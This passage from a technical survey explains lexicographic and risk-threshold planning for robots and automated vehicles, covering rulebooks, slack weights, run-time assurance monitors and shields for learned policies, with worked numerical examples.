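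They tested the version that puts the goal first on Frozen Lake, a standard problem in which a robot slides on an icy grid with holes. In one layout the shortest path has ten steps, but part of it runs beside a hole. The safest strategy there is to keep moving up and back down until the robot happens to slip sideways in the right direction, which takes 34 steps on average. Storm, a widely used program that maximises only the chance of reaching the target, found a strategy with the same chance of success that takes 345 steps.

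On 100 random layouts, Storm's strategy took at least twice as many steps in nine cases out of ten, and at least 1,000 times as many in 23 per cent of them. In one layout it took about 149,000 steps where 13 were enough. A planner that optimises only the top objective can therefore do very badly on the others, even when it could do better on them without doing worse on the top one.

The gain depends on actions tying at the first stage. On the ice, many moves are equally good for reaching the target, which leaves plenty of options for the second stage. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues note that the method extends to three objectives, for example safety, then reaching the goal, then time. For the delivery robot, though, ranking safety first would remove every option except stopping for good, leaving no choice for the later stages.

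### Near-ties over a long trip

Designers therefore want the algorithm to treat near-ties as ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) works through the objectives in order and, in each state, keeps every action whose value is within a small slack ε of the best. But small losses add up. A robot allowed to give up 0.001 of its safety at each of 20 crossings could lose as much as 0.02 over the trip.

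Li and Sun (2017), in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, make a similar criticism of an earlier algorithm that uses slack. They say it works well in experiments but could perform arbitrarily poorly on a badly behaved problem. According to Tercan and Prabhu, its guarantee holds for suitably chosen slacks, but these are generally too small to express what users want.

Li and Sun describe a safer but slower approach that applies each requirement to the whole trip. The planner finds the best achievable value of the top objective, then optimises the next one while keeping the first at that value, and so on down the list. Tercan and Prabhu point out that a similar procedure can be used with thresholds. The planner checks whether any policy can meet the top threshold, then the top two together, and continues until it reaches one that no policy can meet along with those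 above it.

Learning a policy under a threshold by trial and error is harder, because the best action may depend on the past. Suppose the robot has a threshold of 0.005 for the trip and comes to a crossing with a risk of 0.003. It can cross if it has taken a risk of 0.001 so far, but it should look for another way if it has taken 0.004. A policy that considers only the robot's position can't be right in both cases. Tercan and Prabhu explain that the usual equation for the value of a state no longer holds, and that learning methods built on it lose their guarantees. They found that these methods also fail on a common kind of task, in which the main objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the path taken.

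Their alternative adjusts the policy directly. At each step it searches for a change that improves the most important objective still short of its threshold, without worsening any objective ranked above it. It succeeded on tasks where the earlier methods had failed, although these were small benchmark problems.

### The axioms behind a strict ranking

Decision theory addresses whether a strict ranking is a reasonable preference. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for choosing between lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes.

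- Completeness: a person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Anyone who satisfies all four acts as if maximising the average of a single number, called utility. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop continuity for lotteries that include an unsafe outcome. They replace it with an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any safe lottery. If p and q are safe lotteries and x is the unsafe outcome, then

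ε · x + (1 − ε) · p is worse than q, for every ε > 0.

Continuity fails because even a tiny chance of x makes a mixture of p and x worse than q, however good p is, so no mixture is exactly as good as q.

In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can still be represented by utilities, but that these may be lists of numbers compared lexicographically. His theorem left open how long the lists must be. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough when there is a single kind of unsafe outcome. Each safe outcome gets 0 followed by its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets −1 followed by 0. Suppose a prompt delivery has a utility of 10 and a late one has a utility of 4. A prompt delivery with a 0.001 chance of injury is then worth (−0.001, 9.99), and a late delivery with no chance of injury is worth (0, 4). The late delivery ranks higher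 because its first number, 0, is greater than −0.001.

They extend this to sequences of decisions by adding one axiom, memorylessness, under which past events don't affect preferences about the future. In their example, a robot has four steps to move along a row of states, and each time it leaves certain states there is a 0.1 chance of an unsafe outcome. From one starting state, going left is safer, so the robot goes left and gives up a large reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward. Making these choices requires both the probability of safety and the expected reward.

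If future rewards are suitably discounted, there is always a best policy that doesn't randomise, depends only on the present state and works from any starting point. In a constrained MDP, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the trip starts. Shakerinava and colleagues trace this to the risk limit, which violates independence as well as continuity. Under independence, mixing some of a worse option into a better one can never be an improvement. But when the delivery robot's policy as a whole has a limit of 0.005, the long route is better than the short one, which breaks the limit, and the earlier mixture, which takes the short route on one trip in six, is better than either.

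A threshold on expected harm produces the same mixture, so it also violates independence. The axioms therefore support the strict ranking, under which the robot never delivers anything, but not the threshold that lets it make deliveries.

### Whether tiny risks deserve absolute priority

The obvious objection to a strict ranking is that people don't live by one. They drive to the beach although staying at home is a little safer, and it would be strange to call that irrational. If waiting in the shelter had a harm of 0.000501, choosing to stop instead would mean giving up 940,000 deliveries for each injury prevented. A strict ranking would require stopping even if the figure were a billion. It also leaves out harm caused by failing to deliver, unless the designer counts that harm too. If the parcel contains insulin, a robot that stays parked may hurt the patient.

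Shakerinava and colleagues concede much of this. They consider lexicographic objectives appropriate only where objectives can't be traded off, which they say may be less common in practice. The ranking suits one of their examples well, in which a robot can cut through an unsafe region or go round it. A penalty on risk leads to a shorter path that passes through part of the region, while a strict ranking leads round it. Going round carries no risk, so this robot can reach its goal in perfect safety, whereas the delivery robot has no risk-free route.

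A risk threshold keeps tiny differences in risk from overriding the mission. If two options are both below the threshold, the system chooses the one that makes more mission progress, even if its risk is one in a million higher. The designer can still rule out every option above the threshold, however much progress it offers. Many people treat danger in a similar way, ignoring very small risks and refusing large ones almost regardless of the benefit.

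But using a threshold also has weaknesses. If it is set at 0.005, the robot treats harms of 0.0001 and 0.0049 as equal but rejects 0.0051, which is almost the same as 0.0049. If fog pushes every option above the threshold, tiny differences in harm again determine the robot's choice. The threshold still implies a trade-off between injuries and deliveries. A designer who picks 0.0015 instead of 0.0007 lets the robot wait and then go, which gains 1,880 deliveries for each extra injury.

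Another weakness is that the result depends on whether the threshold applies to a single trip or to the whole fleet. A one-in-a-million chance of injury looks negligible for one trip, but a fleet that makes ten million trips a year would injure about ten people. If each robot ignores risks of that size, nobody weighs those ten injuries against anything. A designer can avoid this by deriving the threshold for each trip from the number of injuries that would be tolerable across the fleet. However, that threshold then has to shrink as the fleet grows, and it may fall below the risk of every option that delivers a parcel.

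### Rankings that change with context

The rankings described so far are the same everywhere. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) lets the ranking depend on where the robot is. It describes a car that puts pedestrian safety first in busy urban areas and travel time first on a highway, where there are normally no pedestrians. In a construction zone, the car puts avoiding uneven surfaces first, then pedestrian safety, then speed.

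Their planner works out a separate policy for each context, as if that context applied everywhere, and then uses each policy where its context actually applies. These policies can conflict, even if each makes sense by itself. Suppose the quickest way through a warehouse crosses a slippery patch. In the normal zone, the robot heads for the patch to save time. Once on it, the robot switches to the policy for slippery floors, which gives priority to avoiding slips, and turns back. It then heads for the patch again, and can repeat this forever without delivering its package.

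Rustagi and colleagues detect such conflicts by calculating whether the combined policy has any chance of reaching the goal from each state. If there is a state from which it has no chance, a second program recalculates the policy for the least important context involved, while keeping the actions for the more important contexts fixed. If that doesn't help, the program also recalculates the policy for the next context up, and so on. The designer therefore has to rank the contexts as well as the objectives. The table shows how often the robots reached their goals in simulation, including when the planner had to learn from ten expert demonstrations which context applied where.

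| Simulated robot | Conflicts left in | Conflicts resolved | Resolved, with learned contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater sampler | 88.4% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Warehouse robot | 83% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Taxi | 95.2% | 100% | 62.8% |

The taxi with learned contexts reached its goal on fewer than two-thirds of its trips, although its policy contained no conflicts by the paper's definition. The check requires only that the chance of reaching the goal be above zero, so a policy that succeeds once in a million trips would pass. Comparing the policy's goal probability with the highest achievable one would be a much better test. The method also assumes that some policy can reach the goal from every state, which rules out dead ends.

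Changing the ranking by context is risky when safety is one of the objectives. In Rustagi and colleagues' example, a car on the highway ranks travel time above pedestrian safety, and it would keep that ranking even if someone climbed out of a broken-down car. A single ranking that puts safety first, with a threshold on risk, avoids this problem. On an empty highway, every option's risk to pedestrians is below the threshold, so the car chooses by travel time. When a person appears, the risk rises above the threshold and her safety comes first. Context is more useful for ordering the objectives below safety, such as comfort, battery use and speed, where a mistake about the context does less harm. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which objective comes first in each context is partly an ethical question, and that designers often rely on experts' subjective judgement to answer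 it.

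## Ordering many rules that can conflict

Besides weighing safety, progress and comfort, a self-driving car has to keep to its lane, obey speed limits and avoid holding up traffic, and on some streets it can't do all of these at once. A designer may be certain that avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane, yet have no view on whether protecting property matters more than protecting animals. A lexicographic ordering requires the designer to rank every such pair. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed a looser structure, the rulebook, which lets the designer leave some pairs unranked. They developed it for the cars of nuTonomy, the self-driving company where they worked.

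### Rules, ranks and the test between two outcomes

A rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, which is 0 for full compliance and rises as the violation gets worse. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else on the road. For a speed limit of 45 kilometres per hour, the simplest rule gives 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. But once the car has to exceed the limit, this rule gives the same score to one second at 46 and an hour at 90. Censi and colleagues prefer to measure the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash still slows down as much as possible. A rulebook doesn't rule out any outcome, so the car can still compare its options when all of them are bad.

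A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order. For any two rules, either one ranks higher, or they have equal rank, or they are unranked against each other. An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranking rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

Option x passes this test against y if, for every rule on which x is worse, x is better on a more important rule. If x passes against y but y fails against x, then x is strictly better. When the rules are ranked in a single list, the test gives the lexicographic ordering.

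In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car approaches an obstacle and has four possible paths. A 1 in the table marks a violation.

| Path | Blocked | Crosses lane line | Too close to obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight ahead | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| B: past it, within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| C: round it, over the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| D: further round it | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

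The rule against being blocked ranks highest and path length ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, with neither ranked above the other. B is better than A because it is worse only on length and does better on the top rule, against being blocked. C is better than D because it is shorter, and C and D are both better than A. B and C are incomparable because B is worse on clearance, C is worse on lane keeping, and they tie on the only rule ranked above those two. The car may take either B or C, and the designer can leave that choice to whoever builds the planner.

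A designer who has a preference between the two rules can rank one above the other. In planning tests for a Renault Zoe passing a stationary vehicle, the path crossed the lane line when clearance ranked above lane keeping and stayed in the lane when the ranking was reversed.

Two rules of equal rank don't settle such a conflict either, but the designer may merge them into one. Censi and colleagues allow any formula whose result gets worse whenever either violation does, such as a weighted sum, so a rulebook can include trade-offs at fixed rates between equally important rules. The designer can also add a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these three changes (ranking a pair, merging equals, adding at the bottom) reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook, but this guarantee doesn't cover inserting a rule higher up. A regulator could therefore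 publish a short rulebook and let manufacturers complete it in these ways.

Adding one priority can change which vehicle a car hits. In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When the designers gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle there at a higher speed.

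In 2019, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups.

### Why the preferences never form a cycle

A method that compares options in pairs can easily produce a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose a planner treats two harms as equal when they differ by less than 0.0015 (an invented figure), and then picks the faster route.

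| Route | P(harm) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 10 |

Route 2 is better than route 1 because it is faster and their harms count as equal. Route 3 is better than route 2 for the same reason. But route 1 is better than route 3 because its harm is lower by 0.002, which is too large a difference to count as equal. Each route is worse than one of the others, so none is best.

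This can't happen in a rulebook. Suppose that x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but x does worse than z on some rule r. Among r and the rules above it, let s be a rule on which the three outcomes are not all equal, chosen so that they are equal on every rule above s. Then x can't do worse than y on s, because x would have to do better than y on a higher rule, and they are equal on all of those. For the same reason, y can't do worse than z on s. Since the three are not all equal on s, x must do better than z there. If s were r or ranked equal to r, the same reasoning would show that x does better than z on r, but x does worse there, so s must rank above r. So x does better than z on a more important rule, as the test requires for x to be at least as good as z. Therefore, if A is better than B and B is better than C, C can't be better than A.

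The argument holds only if each outcome has a fixed number on each rule. The planner with three routes broke this condition because it decided separately for each pair of routes what counted as equal.

### Giving each rule a risk measure and a threshold

The original rulebook compares outcomes that have already happened. A planner has to choose before it knows what anyone else will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, closes this gap by giving each rule r a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ. For a trajectory τ, which is the path and speed the car plans to follow, the violation of r is uncertain, and the rule's new value is

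max { ρ(violation of r under τ) − γ, 0 }.

Only the excess over the threshold counts. The designer can use the expected value for one rule and the worst case, VaR, or CVaR for another. Each trajectory still has one fixed number per rule, so the result is a rulebook and contains no cycles. The probabilities may also depend on the trajectory, because other people respond to what the car does.

If any trajectory stays within the threshold on every rule, the best trajectories are exactly those that do. So the rulebook, like a risk limit, gives no reason to reduce risk below the thresholds.

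A chance constraint is a special case with two levels. Suppose the top level has a rule against collisions, measured by 99.9 per cent VaR with a threshold of 0, and the level below has the mission objective. The VaR is 0, and the trajectory therefore has no excess, exactly when the collision probability is 0.001 or less.

The rulebook also ranks trajectories that break the constraint, but VaR is a poor measure for this. If two trajectories could each hit someone at 15 metres per second, one with probability 0.002 and the other with probability 0.5, their VaRs are equal, so the rulebook ranks them by the mission objective. A designer can avoid this by counting any collision as a violation of 1 and using the expected value with a threshold of 0.001. The excess is then the amount by which the collision probability exceeds the limit. This is far smaller for the first trajectory, so it ranks higher.

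### Passing a group of pedestrians

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second on a two-lane road, with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. It can keep its speed, slow gently at 1 metre per second squared, brake hard at 4.5, or keep its speed and move one metre sideways, which leaves enough room to miss anybody who steps out. The last four columns show the four scenarios for whether a pedestrian enters the road.

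| Scenario | Probability | Keep speed | Slow gently | Brake hard | Move over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps out | 0.98 | No | No | No | No |
| Someone steps out regardless | 0.001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone crosses if the car slows at all | 0.009 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone crosses if it slows by more than 3 m/s² | 0.01 | No | No | Yes | No |

When a car slows gently, the chance of somebody entering the road rises from 0.001 to 0.01, because some pedestrians think the car is giving way.

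The most important rule is not to hit pedestrians, and a violation is measured by the square of the speed at impact. Lane keeping comes next, measured in metres of deviation. Traffic flow (how far the car's lowest speed falls short of the speed limit) and comfort (the square of any deceleration beyond 1 metre per second squared) both rank below lane keeping but are not ranked against each other.

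| Manoeuvre | P(someone steps out) | Collision measure if so | Expected collision measure | Lane | Flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 0.01 | 175 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move over | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Over 25 metres, gentle slowing reduces the square of the speed from 225 to 225 − 2 × 1 × 25 = 175, so the car still hits the pedestrian at 13.2 metres per second. The severity falls by about a fifth but the probability rises tenfold, so the expected collision measure rises from 0.225 to 1.75. A planner that assumed pedestrians ignore the car would use a probability of 0.001 for both actions, get 0.175 for gentle slowing, and wrongly conclude that it was safer.

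The best manoeuvre depends on the risk measure and threshold for collisions, and on how much lane deviation the designer accepts. In the next table, the thresholds for flow and comfort are zero.

| Measure for collisions | Collision threshold | Best if lane threshold is below 1 m | Best if it is 1 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Below 0.225 | Brake hard | Move over |
| Expected value | 0.225 or more | Keep speed | Keep speed or move over |
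| VaR at 99.9% or lower | 0 or more | Keep speed | Keep speed or move over |
| Worst case, or VaR above 99.9% | Below 175 | Brake hard | Move over |
| Worst case, or VaR above 99.9% | 175 to just under 225 | Slow gently | Move over |
| Worst case, or VaR above 99.9% | 225 or more | Keep speed | Keep speed or move over |

Gentle slowing is best in only one cell, where the collision threshold is high enough to allow it but too low to allow keeping speed, and the lane threshold rules out moving over. Wongpiromsarn adds that gentle slowing can also be best under CVaR at levels above about 99.87 per cent, where the CVaR of keeping speed rises above 175. The thresholds still matter at these levels, because hard braking and moving over both have a collision risk of zero. At 99.88 per cent, for example, keeping speed has a CVaR of 0.001 × 225 / 0.0012 = 187.5 and gentle slowing has one of 175, so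 gentle slowing is best only if the collision threshold is at least 175 and below 187.5, and the lane threshold is again below one metre. Under expected value, gentle slowing is never best, because any threshold that allows it also allows keeping speed.

In the tied cells of the last column, a vehicle that keeps its speed hits a pedestrian once in 1,000 trips and one that moves over hits nobody, yet the two actions rank equally because both are within every threshold. Adding a rule at the bottom of the rulebook that compares collision risk without a threshold would break the tie in favour of moving over.

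Wongpiromsarn proves that if another trajectory does better than the chosen one on some rule, then the chosen one does better on a rule that is not lower in priority, in at least one scenario with positive probability. In this sense, the rulebook's choices can always be explained. When gentle slowing is best, for example, it does worse than keeping speed on traffic flow, but the car hits the pedestrian more slowly in the scenario where they step out whether or not it slows. This justification is thin because that scenario has a probability of 0.001, while in another, with a probability of 0.009, the pedestrian is in the road only because the car slowed down.

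The example also relies on some strong assumptions. Hard braking stops the car in exactly 25 metres. If the brakes took effect a tenth of a second late, the car would reach the pedestrian at 3.7 metres per second, and the expected collision measure would be 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.27, which is higher than for keeping speed. The car also follows its chosen trajectory to the end, although a real one would brake when somebody stepped out. And the collision rule covers only pedestrians, so moving over counts as having no collision risk even on a road with oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn took the idea for the example from an incident in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

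### Solving one level at a time

With four trajectories, a computer can apply the test to every pair. Wongpiromsarn expects rulebooks to be most useful for comparing a small set of candidates that other planners have produced. The comparison is fast, but it cannot select a good trajectory that no planner proposed. For instance, none of the four manoeuvres above combines slowing down with moving over.

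Searching all possible trajectories is harder. The usual first step is to complete the order by ranking every unranked pair and merging equals, so the rules form a single list. A trajectory that is best under a proper completion is also best under the original rulebook. The planner can then optimise the rules in turn, as Li and Sun describe for ranked objectives. However, ten rules take ten optimisations, each with one more constraint than the last. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical for driving, where the violation measures are discontinuous and nonlinear, so even one optimisation takes a lot of computation.

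The algorithm in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, from September 2026, goes through the levels and solves each one approximately. It describes each policy by a few numbers and divides the space of those numbers into boxes. For each box, it calculates the risk of the policy at the centre and assumes a known limit on how fast risk can change with the numbers. Suppose the risk at the centre is 0.5, risk changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and no point in the box is more than 0.1 from the centre. Every policy in the box then has a risk between 0.3 and 0.7. If the threshold is 0.1, every policy in the box exceeds it by at least 0.2, so the algorithm can discard the box as soon as it finds a policy elsewhere that exceeds the threshold by 0.15.

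The algorithm splits the widest remaining box in two and repeats this until its time runs out, then moves on to the next rule with the boxes that are left. It can stop at any point and return its best policy so far, along with a limit on how far that policy falls short at each level. On a two-dimensional test problem with a known answer, a standard method that always splits the most promising box reached an equally tight limit once it used the same thresholded bounds. But the new algorithm ruled out unsuitable regions much faster, which matters because the next rule chooses from the policies that remain.

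The main test was a simulated merge into a busy motorway lane. The car had five seconds to move into a gap between a vehicle 45 metres ahead and another 35 metres behind, all travelling at about 15 metres per second. Eight numbers described the car's path. The rules, in order of priority, were to avoid a collision, not to make the rear driver brake hard, to keep a three-second gap, and to keep the ride comfortable. The first three used CVaR over 200 simulated combinations of driver behaviour, in which one rear driver in ten, on average, did not respond.

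| Rule | Excess at the start | Excess at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 | 0 |
| Rear driver's braking (m/s²) | 0.28 | 0 |
| Three-second gap | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The search took 50.3 milliseconds on average, close to its limit of 50, and had found its final path within 22. This is fast enough to replan 20 times a second, but it excludes the time spent calculating risks. The algorithm used about 370 risk values per run, each based on up to 200 simulated merges, or up to 74,000 merges in total. The paper suggests replacing the simulator with a neural network, but the guarantee doesn't yet cover the network's errors.

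The guarantee is also weaker in practice because nobody knows the true limit on how fast the risks change. The experiment instead used the steepest change found between random pairs of policies, increased by a safety factor. If the true limit is higher still, the algorithm may discard the box that contains the best policy. The merge scenario was an easy test of the top rule, since the starting path already met the collision threshold. The experiment also combined the collision rules for the front and rear vehicles into one by taking the larger violation. This fails Censi and colleagues' condition for combining rules, because reducing the smaller violation then makes no difference.

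### Packing the ranking into one number

When one rule strictly outranks another and violations of each can take any value, no single score can put all trajectories in the right order. A planner therefore can't use one to avoid working through the levels. Such a score would need a separate interval for each value of the top rule, within which it could vary with the lower rule. Each interval would contain a fraction that belonged to no other. But there are more possible values between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there can't be a separate interval for every value.

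Halder and colleagues get round this by sorting each violation into a small number of intervals. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. Collision avoidance ranks first, with levels 0 and 1, then progress, with levels 0 to 6, and then lane keeping, with levels 0 to 3. The score is

32 × collision level + 4 × progress level + lane level.

Lane keeping can add at most 3 to the score, less than one level of progress, and the two together can add at most 27, less than a collision. Passing the vehicle and returning to the lane scores 5, passing it without returning scores 6 or 7, making little progress while staying in the lane scores 20, and a collision scores 48. In binary, the computer writes the three levels one after another, so adding a rule takes a few more digits instead of another optimisation.

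The method ignores differences within an interval. As with a risk threshold, this keeps most tiny differences from deciding the choice, but it can also reverse the intended order. In the example, one path makes slightly more progress than another and is better under the strict ranking. Both fall into the same progress interval, so the method compares lane keeping and picks the other path. Having only two collision levels is a more serious problem, because a scrape and a full-speed crash count as equal and the choice between them depends on progress. A designer would need several collision levels. Fixed intervals can't produce cycles, though, because a trajectory's level doesn't depend on which other trajectory it is compared with.

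To measure the loss, Halder and colleagues used a problem simple enough to solve exactly, in which one number moves up or down over eight steps and each step has its own rule. In one scenario, with five intervals per rule covering violations from 0 to 10, the average error was 0.9. The planner satisfied the third rule, which was impossible under the strict ranking, by breaking the second more than necessary. Over 10,000 random scenarios, the error shrank as they raised the total number of intervals from 8 to 160.

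The score changes in jumps, so a planner can't use its gradient to improve a trajectory. Halder and colleagues instead try random sequences of steering and speed commands, then shift the search towards those that score best. They try 400 sequences in the first round and gradually fewer in later ones. Because the number of samples is finite, this method may miss the best trajectory.

### Smooth scores and tiered slack

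Planners that follow the slope of a score need that score to be smooth, so a common approach is to replace each jump with an S-shaped curve. This can change how the rules are ranked. Suppose three rules have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so that breaking the first adds a larger penalty than breaking both of the others. With a smooth curve, a trajectory that only just breaks the first rule might receive half the full penalty, or 2. The planner would then choose it over a trajectory that clearly breaks the other two rules, which has a penalty of 3. A steeper curve narrows the region where this happens, but it is nearly flat elsewhere and gives the planner almost no slope to follow. Halder and colleagues make a similar criticism of planners that smooth the calculation of the violations themselves, saying that this sacrifices exactness to make the problem easier to solve.

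Model predictive control, in which a vehicle plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again, often handles ranked rules with slack variables. Each rule i becomes a constraint that the planner may break at a price:

minimise mission cost + Σ Wᵢ · sᵢ, subject to violationᵢ ≤ sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0.

The slack sᵢ is the amount by which the planner breaks rule i, and the weights Wᵢ fall steeply from one tier to the next. A single optimisation covers all the rules, and breaking one no longer makes the problem unsolvable.

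This method is fast, but lower-tier violations can still add up to outweigh a higher-tier one. Suppose the planner adds up violations over 50 time steps, with a weight of 1,000 per metre for clearance and 1 per metre for lane keeping. Coming one centimetre too close to a cyclist at one step adds a penalty of 10. Being half a metre out of lane for all 50 steps adds 25, so the car stays in its lane and passes too close. Larger weights make such reversals rarer, but very large ones cause numerical errors. Halder and colleagues note that weights equivalent to a strict ranking exist only under special conditions, for example when the problem is linear or when each rule is either kept or broken, with no degrees of violation. In other cases, an engineer who wants the exact order has to minimise the slack one tier at a time, with a separate optimisation for each.

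## When a safety function may override the planned action

A planner that handles risk limits and ranked rules is complicated, so it can fail in many ways. It may run out of time, contain a coding error, or rely on a neural network that behaves oddly in situations unlike its training data. Engineers therefore often add a separate safety function that can override the planner and is simple enough to check thoroughly. They have to decide when to allow an override, because it reduces mission progress and can itself cause harm.

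### A planner, a monitor and a trusted controller

Usually, the planner proposes an action and a monitor predicts where it would lead. If the vehicle might not be able to recover from there, a simpler controller takes over. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a separate decider passes control from the pilot to the safety controller and back. The monitors can only report threats, so they can't send the aircraft conflicting commands.

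Suppose (with invented numbers) that a delivery robot drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. A monitor checks the plan every half second. If the planner proposes to keep going, the robot will travel 1 metre before the next check and then need 2 more to stop, so the monitor approves only if at least 3 metres are clear. With 2.8 metres clear, it rejects the proposal and the trusted controller brakes, stopping the robot 0.8 metres short of the obstacle. A monitor that checked only whether the robot could stop now would have approved the proposal, and half a second later the robot would have had 1.8 metres left, too little to stop.

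A state is recoverable if the trusted controller can avoid harm from then on. If the robot starts in a recoverable state, every approved action keeps it in one, and so does the trusted controller. The robot therefore stays safe however bad the planner's proposals are. This reasoning assumes that the monitor's prediction covers everything that could happen before the next check, and that the trusted controller works. Engineers can easily overlook the second assumption if both controllers depend on the same brakes or sensor.

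### Intervening late or early

The planner has the most freedom when the safety function intervenes late, but the recovery then has to be abrupt and leaves little room for error. Intervening earlier allows a gentler recovery but interrupts the planner in many situations it would have handled by itself.

If the robot's safety function brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it can wait until an obstacle is 1 metre away, but if it brakes at 0.5, it has to start 4 metres away. On a wet pavement where the tyres can manage only 1 metre per second squared, the robot hits the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second if it brakes late and stops in time if it brakes early. But people on a busy pavement constantly pass within 4 metres of the robot, and the early function would brake for many of them.

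Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, presents two ways to compute a late recovery for an aircraft heading towards the ground. In the first, the computer repeatedly calculates the path with the most ground clearance and triggers the recovery when that clearance falls to the required margin. In the second, it repeatedly calculates the gentlest path that keeps the required margin and triggers the recovery when that path needs nearly the aircraft's full control. In a simplified two-dimensional case, both methods give the same path at the moment of triggering. Suplisson used the second method for the three-dimensional case because it ran faster.

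### How an override can block the mission

An override can keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. Suppose the planner proposes crossing a stream of pedestrians, the monitor rejects this, and the trusted controller holds the robot still. If the planner doesn't account for the rejection, it proposes the same step half a second later, and the robot may remain stopped indefinitely.

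The robot can also go back and forth. If the trusted controller backs the robot away from a parked bicycle and then returns control, the planner may send it straight back towards the bicycle. Rustagi and colleagues found a similar loop in their warehouse robot, which kept turning back from a slippery patch. A recovery can even create a dead end, for example by moving the robot off a kerb that it can't climb back up.

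A planner can anticipate overrides by including them in its model. Wherever the monitor would reject an action, the model replaces it with what the trusted controller would do, and the planner recalculates the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal. At the junction described earlier, the ramp gave a 0.9 chance of reaching the customer and the kerb 0.8. If the monitor always rejects the ramp, the true chance is 0.8, and if it always rejects both, the chance is 0. A planner that leaves out the monitor still calculates 0.9 and heads for the junction. Including the monitor's rules in the planner is safe, but the monitor shouldn't depend on the planner, because an error in the planner could then disable both.

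### Shielding a learned policy

A shield monitors a policy that a computer has learned by trial and error. It removes dangerous actions and lets the policy choose among the rest. Researchers in formal verification began attaching shields to learned policies in the late 2010s, at first mainly in simulated worlds small enough for a computer to list every state.

To decide which actions to remove, the designer calculates the lowest probability of harm that the system can still achieve after each one:

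η(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · min over a′ of η(s′, a′)

Here 1 replaces the minimum if s′ is a harmful state, and 0 replaces it if the trip has ended safely. The shield removes every action whose η(s, a) exceeds a limit.

Suppose a robot has to travel along an icy canal path of 50 squares (the numbers are again invented). On each square, its chance of sliding into the water is 0.03 if it goes fast, 0.004 if it goes slowly, and zero if it waits. A shield with a limit of 0.01 removes only the fast action. A limit of zero removes both the fast and slow actions, so the robot waits forever.

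The zero limit at least prevents harm for the whole trip, because every action it allows leads to states that also have a risk-free action. A positive limit caps the risk of each step but not the total. If the robot goes slowly over all 50 squares, the shield allows every step, but the robot has an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.996⁵⁰) of falling in. A shield that deducted each step's risk from a limit of 0.01 for the whole trip would stop the robot after two squares.

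The guarantee requires a model of the surroundings, but not of the policy or its reward. If the limit is zero, the model has to include every possible outcome, but the exact probabilities don't matter. If the limit is positive, the calculated risk must never be lower than the true risk. For example, if the model leaves out the ice, the safety function allows the fast action everywhere.

A designer can add the shield after training or train the policy with it in place. A policy trained without the shield may have learned to go fast along the canal. Once the shield is added, the policy keeps choosing to go fast, the shield replaces that action with waiting, and the robot never moves. Training with the shield encourages the policy to learn the slow action. But the robot then never falls during training, so the policy may be dangerous if the shield later fails.

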